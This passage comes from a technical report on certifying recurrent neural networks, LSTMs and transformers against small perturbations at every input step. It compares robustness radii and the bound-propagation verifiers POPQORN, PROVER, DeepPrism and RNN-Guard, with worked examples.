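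The order can also mislead when all the numbers come from one method, because proofs usually lose precision on larger sets. Many proofs enclose a curve such as tanh between two straight lines, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a short piece of the curve is closer to a straight line than a long piece. They compare tanh on the ranges from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2. If the lines are parallel, the gap between them is 0.08 on the shorter range and 0.28 on the longer one. Hidden states have wider ranges when all steps may change than when one step changes, so an every-step certificate far below the single-step certificates may reflect a less precise proof as well as a more vulnerable model.

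### The linear case

For a linear margin, all these radii have exact formulas. Let the present margin be m, and let step t have weight vector w_t. The largest fall under an every-step limit is again ε times the sum of all ‖w_t‖_q. The long vector has a single weight vector w, made up of all the w_t. The radii are therefore

r_t = m / ‖w_t‖_q, R = m / ‖w‖_q and ε* = m / (‖w_1‖_q + … + ‖w_T‖_q).

Suppose the margin is 1 and the input has 100 steps with one feature each, all with a weight of 0.1. An attacker who may change only one step has to move it by 10 to bring the margin to zero, so the single-step radius is 10. If all steps may change, moving each by 0.1 is enough, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The every-step radius is therefore 0.1. Under the 2-norm, w has length 0.1 × √100 = 1, so the radius R is 1.

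If the last step instead has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0, the classifier ignores everything but the last reading. An attacker must move that reading by 1, and changing the other 99 doesn't help. The smallest single-step radius, the whole-sequence radius and the every-step radius are therefore all 1.

The two classifiers have the same R under the 2-norm, but their every-step radii differ by a factor of 10. Someone who knows only R has to assume the worse case and report an every-step radius of R / √100 = 0.1. This value is exact for the classifier with equal weights, but it is only a tenth of the true radius for the one that uses only the last reading.

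Many sequence models resemble the second classifier more than the first, because they give recent steps more weight. Suppose the last step has weight 1 and each earlier step has 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. With a margin of 1 and 100 steps, the weights add up to about 10, so the every-step radius is about 0.1. R is 0.436, and the conversion gives 0.044, less than half the true value. With 1,000 steps, the every-step radius and R hardly change, because the additional early steps have almost no weight, but the conversion divides R by √1000 and gives 0.014. This loss matters in practice because randomized smoothing usually proves a whole-sequence radius under the 2-norm.

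A method that can work with other distances avoids the conversion. Brau and colleagues define a robustness radius for any distance between inputs, not only for p-norms. One can choose the distance

D(x, x′) = largest ‖x_t − x′_t‖_p over all steps t.

The every-step set is then a ball of radius ε, and the every-step radius is an ordinary single-vector radius, both measured with D. Their argument from steepness to radius still works if L limits how much the scores change per unit of D. For a linear margin, the steepness with respect to D is the sum of all ‖w_t‖_q. This sum is 10 for the classifier with equal weights and 1 for the one that uses only the last step, so it distinguishes two classifiers whose weights have the same 2-norm. However, many verification programs accept only a p-norm ball around one vector.

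### Combining single-step radii

Since r_t = m / ‖w_t‖_q, the dual norm of the weights at step t is m / r_t. Putting this into the formula for the every-step radius cancels m and leaves

ε* = 1 / (1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + … + 1/r_T).

The single-step radii r_t combine into the every-step radius by the same formula as resistors in parallel. A change of size ε at step t uses up a fraction ε/r_t of the margin, and the prediction can change once these fractions add up to 1. A step with an infinite radius adds nothing to the sum.

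For example, suppose the margin is 1 and three steps have ‖w_t‖_q equal to 1, 2 and 5. The single-step radii are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the every-step radius is 1/(1 + 2 + 5) = 0.125. Under the 2-norm, R is 1/√30, about 0.183, and R / √3 is about 0.105. The four numbers in the ordering are 0.105, 0.125, 0.183 and 0.2.

Whole-sequence radii follow a similar rule, in which each reciprocal enters with the power q:

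1/R^q = 1/r_1^q + … + 1/r_T^q.

For p = ∞, q is 1 and this is the rule for ε*. For p = 1, q is ∞ and R equals the smallest single-step radius, since an attacker with a fixed total does best by putting all of it into the most sensitive step. For the 100 equal weights of 0.1, R is 10 under the 1-norm, 1 under the 2-norm and 0.1 under the ∞-norm. A whole-sequence radius for p = 1 can therefore greatly understate the danger from small changes at many steps.

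The rule does not hold for neural networks, so adding up the reciprocals of single-step radii does not give an every-step radius. Single-step radii are easier to prove, though, and they show which steps matter. *POPQORN* computes one under the 2-norm for every point of a handwritten digit in its pen-stroke experiment. Later points tend to have larger certified radii than earlier ones, probably because changing a late displacement moves fewer of the points.

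However, the rule can overestimate the every-step radius. Suppose the margin is 1 − x_1 x_2 and both inputs are 0. Changing either input alone leaves the margin at 1, so both single-step radii are infinite and the rule gives an infinite every-step radius. But when both inputs can change by up to ε, the smallest margin is 1 − ε², so the exact every-step radius is 1. Under the 2-norm, R is √2, and dividing it by √2 gives the every-step radius exactly. The ordering of the radii still holds, but no formula that uses only the single-step radii can give the correct every-step radius for all margins, because a constant margin of 1 has the same infinite single-step radii but an infinite every-step radius.

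The rule can also underestimate the every-step radius. For the margin 1 − max(x_1, x_2) at the origin, each single-step radius is 1. Raising both inputs by the same amount lowers the margin no more than raising one, so the every-step radius is also 1, while the rule gives 0.5. A classifier that raises an alarm when the highest reading passes a threshold behaves this way.

The product example is more worrying because LSTMs and attention compute many products. In an LSTM, a change at an early step can open a gate, and a change at a later step can supply the content that passes through it. Either change alone may have little effect. Single-step certificates cannot rule out a failure that needs both changes, even if all the certified radii are large.

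Sensitivities can still be added across steps if each of them is valid while the other steps change too. Choose a limit ε_0, and let L_t be the largest dual norm that the gradient of the margin with respect to step t takes anywhere in the every-step set with limit ε_0. Then the every-step radius is at least the smaller of

m / (L_1 + … + L_T) and ε_0.

The cap is necessary because the sensitivities are valid only up to ε_0. For the margin 1 − x_1 x_2, the gradient with respect to x_1 is −x_2. At the origin it is 0, so the single-step radius is infinite. When both inputs may change by up to ε_0, the gradient's largest magnitude is ε_0. The bound is then the smaller of 1/(2ε_0) and ε_0. It is largest when ε_0 is about 0.71, which gives a certified radius of about 0.71. This radius is valid but smaller than the exact value of 1.

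The unproven estimate in *POPQORN* has the same form. It is adapted from an estimate for single vectors, which divides the margin by the largest dual norm of the whole gradient. For sequences, *POPQORN* divides instead by the sum of the largest dual norms at the individual steps, each taken over a set in which all steps may change. However, *POPQORN* estimates these maxima without proving limits on them, so they can be too low. For the plain recurrent network with 32 hidden units and 14 steps, the average estimate under the 1-norm is 1.93, while the average successful attack has a size of 1.63. If both averages cover the same inputs, the estimate must exceed the exact radius for at least some of them.

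### The ∞-norm

For p = ∞ the factor T^(1/p) is 1, and the every-step set is the same as the whole-sequence ball, since both let each of the Td input numbers change independently by up to ε. R and ε* are therefore equal, and a whole-sequence certificate needs no conversion. The single-step radii can still be much larger. One can unroll the recurrent network for the given T and pass it to any verifier that supports its operations. The perturbation set is no harder to describe than for an image classifier with Td pixels, but the network still differs in ways that affect the proof.

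A linear recurrence with one hidden unit multiplies a disturbance by the same recurrent weight at every step. If the weight is 1.1, a disturbance at the first of 100 steps is about 12,500 times as large by the last, after 99 multiplications. If the weight is 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size. The flat parts of tanh limit such growth in a real recurrent network, but a verifier has to prove that the hidden states reach those parts.

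A recurrent network also gets deeper as the input gets longer, because it has as many layers as the sequence has steps, whereas an ordinary image classifier has the same number of layers for every image. Errors from bounding tanh or a product at one step carry over to the next. Computation grows as well. On a server with 16 graphics processors, *POPQORN* needed about 4 hours to certify 1,000 inputs for LSTMs with 4 steps and one day for LSTMs with 14 steps, which is about 6 times as long for 3.5 times as many steps.

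The same recurrent network can read inputs of many lengths, so it has no fixed Td. A certificate for a window of 100 readings applies to a 100-dimensional space and does not carry over to a window of 101. How the radius changes with length depends on how the network combines the steps. Zhang and colleagues describe a readout that adds a contribution W_o h_t from every hidden state, then simplify it to use only the last state. In a linear version of the summed readout, suppose each reading adds 0.05 to the margin and has a weight of 0.5.

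| Steps | Margin | Single-step radius | R (2-norm) | Every-step radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

For the longer sequence, the single-step radius is five times as large and R under the 2-norm is more than twice as large. The every-step radius stays the same, because the margin and the largest possible fall in the margin both grow in proportion to T. An engineer who compared the two windows by R would conclude that the longer one tolerates more sensor error, which is wrong when errors can occur at every reading. If instead the margin stays at 1 while each further reading adds another weight of 0.5, the every-step radius falls from 0.1 at 20 steps to 0.02 at 100.

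### What POPQORN's overall distortion means

A footnote in *POPQORN* gives the overall distortion allowed for an input of m steps as m^(1/p) ε, where ε is the every-step radius and m is written T here. The table applies this formula to the average certified radii of the plain recurrent network with 32 hidden units.

| | 4 steps | 7 steps | 14 steps | Ratio of 4 to 14 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
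| 2-norm, certified ε | 0.2026 | 0.1045 | 0.0493 | 4.1 |
| 2-norm, T^(1/2) ε | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 2.2 |
| 1-norm, certified ε | 1.0551 | 0.4492 | 0.1459 | 7.2 |
| 1-norm, T ε | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The 0.41 in the second row is the whole-sequence norm of the largest change that the certificate covers, not a whole-sequence radius. A covered change reaches that norm only if it moves each of the four steps by the full 0.2026. A change of 0.25 at one step and 0 at the others has a smaller norm, but the certificate doesn't cover it. The largest whole-sequence ball that the certificate fully covers has a radius of 0.2026, as the inner inclusion requires. Comparing 0.41 with the 2-norm radius of an ordinary image classifier would therefore make the recurrent network look twice as robust as it has been proved to be. For the 14-step network, the exaggeration would be a factor of √14, about 3.7.

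Multiplying an attack's per-step radius by T^(1/p) gives a valid upper bound on R, because a failure found in the every-step set also lies in the larger ball. The average attack on the 4-step network changed each step by at most 1.3768 under the 2-norm. The factor here is 2, so the average exact R is at most 2.75, while the certificate shows only that it is at least 0.2026.

The converted figures are still useful for comparing sequence lengths. Between 4 and 14 steps, they fall by a factor of 2.2 or 2.1, depending on the norm, whereas the certified ε falls by a factor of 4.1 or 7.2. Under the ∞-norm, where conversion changes nothing, the certified ε falls by a factor of 2.3. Conversion therefore makes the declines similar across all three norms.

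The size of the steps probably explains this. All these networks classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. If the experiment cut each image into equal pieces, a step had 196 pixels in the 4-step version, 112 in the 7-step version and 56 in the 14-step version. The main text of *POPQORN* does not specify how the images were cut, but its results are consistent with equal pieces. With d pixels per step, the exact 2-norm radius can be at most √d times the exact ∞-norm radius. The certified 2-norm radii are 10.7, 8.0 and 5.9 times the certified ∞-norm radii for 4, 7 and 14 steps, which is 76%, 75% and 79% of √d. If the steps had the same number of pixels in all three versions, there would be no obvious reason for the ratio to fall so regularly.

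If the steps did shrink in this way, much of the fall in the 2-norm column comes from measuring the norm over fewer pixels per step. A change spread evenly over the image has a norm √(196/56), or about 1.9, times smaller on 56 pixels than on 196, so the certified ε would be that much smaller for 14 steps than for 4 even if both networks tolerated the same change at every pixel. The remaining factor of 2.2 reflects differences between the networks and the precision of the proofs.

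*Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) divides the same images differently, with one row of 28 pixels at each step, and shows misclassifications after changes of at most 0.07 per pixel. This limit is 0.07 under the ∞-norm however the images are divided, but the 2-norm size per step of a change of exactly 0.07 at every pixel depends on how many pixels each step contains.

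| Steps | Pixels per step | 2-norm per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 196 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 112 | 0.74 |
| 14 | 56 | 0.52 |
| 28 | 28 | 0.37 |

With a single step, the every-step set, the whole-sequence ball and the single-step set are the same, so the radius is that of an ordinary classifier. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) includes this case, using LSTMs that read digit images in 1, 2, 4 or 7 steps, with a 2-norm limit on each step. It also splits small colour photographs (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each) into 8, 12, 24 or 32 steps.

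Suppose a verifier limits the change at each step to the same 2-norm ε whether a photograph is split into 8 steps or 32, and each of the 8 steps combines 4 of the 32. A change with norm at most ε on a large step also has norm at most ε on each of its four small steps, but four small steps that each change by ε have a combined norm of 2ε. The 32-step test therefore allows every change that the 8-step test allows, plus others, so a lower share of certified photographs at 32 steps could come from the larger set of changes rather than from the network or the verifier. For both tests to allow the same even change at every pixel, the 8-step limit has to be twice the 32-step limit.

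## Computing the radius by propagating bounds through the steps

An engineer can use bound propagation to try to prove that the margin stays positive everywhere in the chosen perturbation set. The verifier fixes ε and computes limits on each hidden unit after step 1 that hold for every x_1 in its ball. It combines these with the ball around x_2 to compute limits on the hidden state after step 2, and continues this way up to step T. The limits on the final state give a lower bound on the margin. If this bound is positive, every sequence in P_T gets the same prediction.

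The verifier finds the radius by repeating this proof attempt for different values of ε. Ten bisections narrow a starting range of 0 to 1 to a width of about 0.001. *POPQORN* stops after a set number of rounds or once the remaining range is below a tolerance. Some verifiers choose their limits by random sampling or a heuristic search, so a proof can fail at one ε and succeed at a slightly larger one. Bisection may then miss the largest ε at which the verifier could have proved robustness. The radius it returns is still valid, because each proof also covers all smaller values of ε.

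### Intervals and shared inputs

The simplest bounds are one interval per hidden unit. To find the largest possible input to a unit's tanh, the verifier takes the upper end of every interval that enters with a positive weight and the lower end of every interval that enters with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the smallest. Since tanh is increasing, applying it to these two values gives the ends of the unit's new interval. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The resulting bounds are sound but can be very loose.

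Take a linear recurrence with two hidden units that start at zero:

u_t = v_{t−1}, v_t = v_{t−1} + x_t.

Suppose unit v adds up the inputs and unit u holds the sum from one step earlier. Let the margin be 1 + u_T − v_T and every clean input be zero. Then u_T − v_T = −x_T, so the margin is 1 − x_T and the exact every-step radius is 1 for every T.

With intervals, v_t lies between −tε and tε, because each step can add up to ε in either direction. At the end, u_T lies between −(T−1)ε and (T−1)ε, and v_T between −Tε and Tε. The lower bound on the margin is

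1 − (T−1)ε − Tε = 1 − (2T−1)ε,

so intervals certify only 1/(2T−1). For 100 steps this is about 0.005, a two-hundredth of the true radius. The bound describes a case in which the first 99 inputs are all −ε for the purpose of computing u_T and all +ε for the purpose of computing v_T. No single sequence does this, but the two intervals contain no information about which inputs the units share.

Keeping the inputs as symbols fixes this problem. Then u_T = x_1 + … + x_{T−1} and v_T = x_1 + … + x_T. The shared terms cancel in the difference, so the verifier certifies the full radius of 1.

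However, the cancellation happens only if the verifier subtracts one score from the other before it computes limits. Suppose 1 + u_T and v_T are the scores of two classes. A verifier that compares the lowest value of one score with the highest value of the other needs 1 − (T−1)ε to exceed Tε, so the radius is again 1/(2T−1), even with perfect linear expressions for both scores. The conditions in *POPQORN* and *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* compare the scores separately in this way. Ryou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues bound the difference of the two scores instead. Anyone implementing the published condition can do the same by subtracting one row of the output matrix from the other before computing any bounds.

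### Enclosing tanh between two lines

In a real recurrent network, tanh prevents the verifier from writing the final state as a linear expression in the inputs. *POPQORN* therefore encloses tanh between two lines. Write y_t = W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1} + b for the vector that enters tanh at step t. If one of its entries y is known to lie between l and u, the verifier picks slopes and constants such that

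α_L y + β_L ≤ tanh(y) ≤ α_U y + β_U for all y from l to u.

Let w be the rival's row of W_o minus the predicted class's row. The rival's lead is w h_T + c, where c is a constant. This lead is the negative of the margin, so the proof succeeds if an upper bound on the lead is negative.

To get an upper bound, the verifier replaces each entry of h_T by its upper line where w has a positive entry and by its lower line where w has a negative one. Multiplying each entry of w by the chosen slope gives a new row vector Λ_T, and the constants add up to a number η_T:

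lead ≤ Λ_T y_T + η_T + c = Λ_T W_x x_T + (Λ_T W_h) h_{T−1} + Λ_T b + η_T + c.

The previous state h_{T−1} now appears with the coefficients Λ_T W_h, just as h_T appeared with the coefficients w. The verifier repeats the replacement with these coefficients to get Λ_{T−1}, and continues backwards until only the inputs and the initial state remain:

lead ≤ Λ_1 W_h h_0 + Σ_t (Λ_t W_x x_t + Λ_t b + η_t) + c.

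The right side is linear in each x_t. By Hölder's inequality at each step, the permitted changes can raise it by at most the sum given earlier,

ε‖Λ_1 W_x‖_q + … + ε‖Λ_T W_x‖_q.

The derivation assumes that the limits l and u are known. The verifier computes them by applying the same backward substitution to every entry of y_t, starting with the earliest step. Each step requires substituting back through all the steps before it, so the total number of tanh layers traversed over T steps grows like T(T+1)/2. For 100 steps, the total is 5,050, compared with 100 for a single backward pass from the output.

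### Why the slopes depend on ε

*POPQORN* needs bisection to find ε because the slopes of the lines, and with them every Λ_t and η_t, change with ε. The lines have to enclose tanh over the whole range from l to u, and a larger ε widens this range. Setting the bound to zero and solving for ε directly therefore doesn't work.

A two-step tanh version of the earlier recurrence shows the effect. Let v_1 = tanh(x_1), u_2 = tanh(v_1) and v_2 = tanh(v_1 + x_2), with margin 1 + u_2 − v_2 and clean inputs of zero. The smallest margin is 1 − 2 tanh(ε/2), which reaches zero at the exact radius, ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

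Suppose the verifier encloses each tanh between two parallel lines with the slope of the chord from l to u. At ε = 0.5, v_1 lies within ±0.46. The input to the tanh in u_2 has the same range, which gives a chord slope of 0.93, whereas the input to the tanh in v_2 lies within ±0.96, which gives a slope of 0.77. In the difference, v_1 therefore keeps a coefficient of 0.16 instead of cancelling. The gaps between the lines reduce the margin by a further 0.09.

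| ε | Slopes for u_2 and v_2 | Smallest margin, exact | Bound from lines | Bound from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 and 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 and 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.45 | −0.18 |
| 0.92 | 0.85 and 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.55 |

The linear bounds certify a radius of about 0.92, and the interval bounds certify 0.39. The linear bounds are nearly tight for small ε, but their error grows faster than ε, so a network with a large true radius can be harder to certify tightly than one with a small true radius.

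### How much of POPQORN's decline is looseness?

As the number of steps increased from 4 to 14, the average ∞-norm radius that *POPQORN* certified for plain networks with 32 hidden units fell 56%, from 0.0190 to 0.0083, while the size of the successful attacks rose 13%. If the exact radius had also risen by 13%, bounds as tight as those at 4 steps would have certified 0.0214 at 14 steps. The radius actually certified was only 39% of that, so on this assumption looser bounds explain the whole fall.

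The attacks cannot confirm the assumption. If every exact radius were five times the certified one, the exact radius would fall from 0.095 to 0.042, which is consistent with all the attack results. The attack sizes also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.20 at 14 steps, and each length has its own trained network.

Comparing the effects of length and width makes it more plausible that the bounds are loose. The table shows the average attack radius divided by the average certified radius for the plain networks.

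| Hidden units | 4 steps | 7 steps | 14 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13 | 19 | 35 |
| 64 | 14 | 20 | 38 |
| 128 | 15 | – | – |

Quadrupling the number of hidden units barely changes the ratio, but multiplying the number of steps by 3.5 nearly triples it, as expected if each step passes its errors to the next through W_h. This pattern agrees with the unproven estimate mentioned earlier, which also suggested that most of the decline comes from the proof. Determining the exact share would require the exact radii.

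### The products inside an LSTM

Two lines are enough for tanh because it depends on one variable. The LSTM's update equations also contain three products per unit at each step, and both factors of a product can change with the input. To see the difficulty, write the two factors as a_0 + Δa and b_0 + Δb, where a_0 and b_0 are their middle values. Then

ab = a_0 b_0 + b_0 Δa + a_0 Δb + Δa Δb.

The first three terms describe a plane over the two variables. The last term is nonlinear and can take any value between −rs and rs when |Δa| ≤ r and |Δb| ≤ s. A verifier can therefore enclose the product between two parallel planes whose vertical distance is 2rs. This distance is zero if only one factor can change, which makes the plane exact, and it quadruples if both ranges double. Perturbing all steps widens the ranges of both factors at once, so it is harder to certify an LSTM against perturbations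 at every step than at one.

In an LSTM each gate is a sigmoid σ, an S-shaped function with values from 0 to 1, so the verifier has to enclose the surfaces σ(v) tanh(z) and σ(v) z. *POPQORN* encloses each surface between two planes tilted to fit it, which it finds by gradient descent. Horizontal planes at the surface's highest and lowest points would always be valid too, but they would discard the connection to the inputs, as intervals do. An LSTM with 32 units and 14 steps has 3 × 32 × 14 = 1,344 products, each of which needs an upper and a lower plane, and the verifier has to find these planes again for every ε it tries.

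Ryou and colleagues replaced this search in PROVER with a small linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For a lower plane, the verifier samples 100 points from the rectangle in which v and z lie. It then chooses the plane's three coefficients to minimise the total distance to the surface while keeping the plane below the surface at every sampled point. The plane may still rise above the surface between samples, so the verifier computes the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount. The largest violation occurs at a corner of the rectangle or at a point where a derivative is zero, so the verifier can find it exactly by solving polynomial equations of degree at most four. The bound is therefore sound for any sample, although a bad sample makes it looser.

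The planes that fit each surface best may not give the best bound on the margin. PROVER therefore computes five candidates for each plane, one by sampling the whole rectangle and four by sampling the triangles that its diagonals cut off. Each candidate is a valid bound over the whole rectangle, and so is any weighted average of them. PROVER then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin.

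In a worked example, a single LSTM cell receives one input between −1.2 and 1.2, and the verifier must prove that one output always exceeds the other. With a single plane on each side of every surface, it can show only that the difference is at least −0.11. Adjusting the weights raises this lower bound to 0.01, which completes the proof for the same cell and input range.

This made it feasible to certify speech classifiers, which POPQORN could not handle. Ryou and colleagues certified a spoken-digit network that has two LSTM layers with 32 units each and classifies 83.6% of unaltered recordings correctly. They also verified a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers and 256 units.

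### Flatter planes in 2025

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, changed the rule for choosing the planes. Their verifier, DeepPrism, considers the solid between the upper and lower plane. It minimises a weighted sum of the solid's height at the centre, which determines its volume, and the amounts by which the planes' corners lie above or below their centres, which stand in for its surface area. On digit images with ε = 0.012, the three verifiers certified these percentages, using one plane on each side of every surface:

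| Steps | Hidden units | LSTM layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

The improvement more likely comes from the corner term in Lin and colleagues' objective than from choosing the two planes together, which is their explanation. The corner term favours flatter planes, which have smaller coefficients and so pass on less of the uncertainty from earlier steps. Optimising the two planes separately would give the same planes, because each part of the objective contains only one of them and no constraint links the two. The height term probably doesn't explain much of the gain either. It is close to what PROVER minimises, because the average height of a plane over a rectangle equals its height at the centre.

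DeepPrism's advantage over PROVER is smaller elsewhere. For spoken digits at −90 dB, DeepPrism certified 88% and PROVER 86%. For film reviews with ε = 0.07, DeepPrism certified 59% and PROVER 48%. Lin and colleagues found little difference between the two rules when each surface had several candidate planes, as in PROVER's refinement. Dividing the rectangle more finely helped much more. For a two-layer LSTM on 4-step digit images with ε = 0.020, the certified share rose from 18% with two triangles to 64% with sixteen rectangles, which took about 2.7 times as long to compute.

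The comparisons with RNN-Guard need some caution. Its reported percentages for spoken digits at five noise levels are 51, 39, 27, 11 and 0, and the same numbers appear in the same order for film reviews, where ε has different values and a different unit. This is probably a copying error, so at least one of the two series is unreliable.

### Zonotopes

Backward substitution starts again at the output, or at some hidden unit, for every quantity it bounds. A zonotope allows the verifier to carry the shared inputs forwards instead. It describes the hidden state as

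h = g_0 + g_1 s_1 + … + g_N s_N, with every s_i between −1 and 1.

The vector g_0 is the centre, and each s_i is a symbol that several units may share. For an every-step set under the ∞-norm, each of the Td input numbers starts with its own symbol, with coefficient ε. Matrix multiplication and addition act on the vectors g_i exactly, so a zonotope also recovers the radius of 1 in the linear recurrence. Each unit's limits are its entry in g_0 plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the other g_i.

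At a tanh, the verifier encloses the curve between two parallel lines, multiplies the unit's coefficients by their slope, and adds a new symbol for the gap. Cert-RNN, a verifier from 2021, works this way. Zhang and colleagues describe its lines as having the slope of the chord, as in the two-step example above. Cert-RNN uses planes for the products in an LSTM. Lin and colleagues report that it refined these planes by distinguishing several cases and obtained better results than POPQORN.

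A zonotope needs only one pass through the sequence, but the number of symbols grows with each step. A plain network with 32 units and 100 steps of one feature ends with 100 input symbols and 3,200 symbols for gaps. Zonotopes also require the upper and lower lines to be parallel, while backward substitution allows them to have different slopes.

Another drawback of parallel lines is that the parallelogram they form with the limits l and u extends above and below the values tanh can take. If x_1 lies between −2 and 2, the chord has a slope of 0.48 and the upper line lies 0.28 above it. The zonotope therefore includes values of v_1 = tanh(x_1) up to 1.25, although tanh never exceeds 1. The next step then has to enclose tanh over an unnecessarily wide range, which makes its parallelogram larger.

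RNN-Guard avoids some of this by using two zonotopes. The main one tracks the relations between units, and the support zonotope excludes values that the main one includes unnecessarily. The true state must lie in both, so the verifier can use the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits for each unit. In the example, a simple box around the values of tanh would reduce the upper limit from 1.25 to 0.96.

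Zhang and colleagues prove that this intersection is more precise than an ordinary zonotope and has the same time complexity. In their tests, it raised certified accuracy by a factor of up to 2.18, from 6.80% to 14.81% for an LSTM on film reviews. The network did not change, so the whole gain came from a more precise proof. Most reviews remained uncertified, though, and training the network for certification helped far more.

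### Splitting and star sets

When a proof fails, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* does this for hidden units whose input may be positive or negative. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit lies between −0.04 and 0.09. The two parallel lines that enclose the ReLU have a slope of 0.69 and are 0.028 apart. If the verifier treats negative and positive inputs as separate cases, the unit is exactly linear in each and the gap disappears. For a tanh unit, splitting only narrows the gap. The certificate is valid if the proof succeeds in both cases.

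Splitting k units can produce 2^k cases, so the method splits only those with the highest estimated contribution to the predicted class's score. It splits them in order of time, because tighter bounds at an early step improve the bounds at all later steps.

Each test increased ε in increments of 0.001 until the ordinary proof failed, then applied splitting at that value. For networks with 32 ReLU units that read small photographs, splitting fixed 33 of 47 failed proofs at 8 steps but only 17 of 50 at 32 steps. For LSTMs with 16 units on digit images, it fixed 23 of 27 at one step and 8 of 50 at 7 steps. A limited number of splits removes a smaller share of the error when more steps have contributed to it. Each fixed proof shows only that the radius is 0.001 larger than before, so the counts don't measure how far splitting can extend the radius.

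A star set describes the hidden state more flexibly than a zonotope, which suits this kind of splitting. It has the same form, g_0 + g_1 s_1 + … + g_N s_N, but the symbols may satisfy any system of linear inequalities instead of each lying between −1 and 1. The condition that a unit's input is positive is one such inequality, so a star set can include it exactly and keep its consequences for all other units and for the inputs. A zonotope cannot include the extra inequality, so the verifier has to approximate it.

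A verifier that uses star sets can compute the exact set of possible outputs of a ReLU recurrent network by splitting every undecided unit, if the number of cases stays manageable. For tanh and LSTM gates it still has to approximate the curves, but it can use more than two lines per curve. However, finding a unit's bounds requires solving a linear programme, whereas with a zonotope it only requires a sum of absolute values.

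### Limits that hold for every length

The certificates so far apply to one length T, but an invariant can cover all lengths. It is a set of hidden states that contains the initial state, and from any state in the set, every permitted input leads to a state in the set. If the margin is positive for every state in the set, the prediction is stable after any number of steps.

For example, let h_t = tanh(0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t), with h_0 = 0 and every x_t between −0.1 and 0.1. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is an invariant, because from any state inside it, the next state has magnitude at most tanh(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1), which is about 0.197. The verifier therefore checks one update instead of T.

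In the linear recurrence from the beginning of this section, the set of states in which u and v differ by at most ε is invariant, because v_t − u_t equals x_t whatever the previous state, and x_t is at most ε in size. The margin on this set is at least 1 − ε, so a single argument proves the radius of 1 for every T. No bounded interval for v is invariant, since v can grow by ε at every step. As with linear bounds, the argument works because it uses a relation between the two units rather than separate limits on each.

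Ryou and colleagues mention an earlier method that infers such invariants automatically by binary search, but it applies only to plain recurrent networks. Invariants are also difficult to use for a particular input sequence, because the same input range has to cover every step, while the clean readings usually change from step to step. If the pump's readings vary between −1 and 1 and the sensor error is 0.02, the range has to run from −1.02 to 1.02. The proof would then have to show that all sequences of readings in this range get the same label, which is false for any useful classifier. Invariants are better suited to a constant clean input, or to a property that should hold for every input, such as an upper limit on a control signal.

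### Attention when every position changes

The main difficulty with attention is that it multiplies the input by itself. With M = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d, the similarity score between steps i and j is x_i M x_jᵀ. After a perturbation it becomes

x_i M x_jᵀ + δ_i M x_jᵀ + x_i M δ_jᵀ + δ_i M δ_jᵀ.

Only the last term is nonlinear, and it is zero unless both steps change. If the adversary can change k steps, the term can be nonzero in k² first-layer scores, including those that compare a changed step with itself. In a sequence of 100 steps, that is 1 of the 10,000 scores when one step can change and all 10,000 when every step can.

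The softmax adds another problem, because the attention weights must add up to 1 and bounding them separately loses this constraint. Suppose a step attends equally to 100 steps, so each weight is 0.01, and all the values it averages are 1. The output is exactly 1 however the weights shift. If every score can change by 0.1 in either direction, each weight can lie between 0.0082 and 0.0122, so a verifier that bounds the weights separately gives an output range of 0.82 to 1.22. If only one score can change, the same calculation gives 0.998 to 1.002. As in the interval example, losing a relation between quantities loosens the bounds, and the effect is much larger when all of them can change.

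Next, each attention weight multiplies a transformed input vector. Both factors change in every product when all steps are perturbed, but in only one product per row of the attention matrix when a single step is perturbed. Single-step perturbations have this advantage only in the first layer, because attention mixes the steps and later layers then receive changes at every position. Those changes still tend to be smaller when they come from one input step.

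A certificate for a transformer may therefore cover far less than every step. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which presents an early verifier for these models, lets one or two words of a sentence change. In this report's notation, its certificates are for P_1 and P_2, not P_T. An ∞-norm certificate for an image transformer does cover every step if the ball includes all pixels, because every patch can then change at once. Ryou and colleagues suggest that their way of fitting planes would extend to transformers, but their experiments use LSTMs.

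### Sequence lengths and model sizes

The table lists the recurrent models in the main experiments discussed here. All of these experiments allow every step to change.

| Work | Model | Steps | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| *POPQORN*, 2019 | Plain and LSTM, digit images | 4 to 14 | 32 to 128 |
| Ryou and colleagues, 2020 | LSTM, spoken digits | 14.7 on average | 32 in each of 2 layers |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | LSTM, digit images | 4 and 7 | 32 to 128 |
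| *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, 2026 | Plain, photographs and pen strokes | 8 to 45 | 16 to 128 |
| The same work | LSTM, digit images | 1 to 7 | 4 to 32 |

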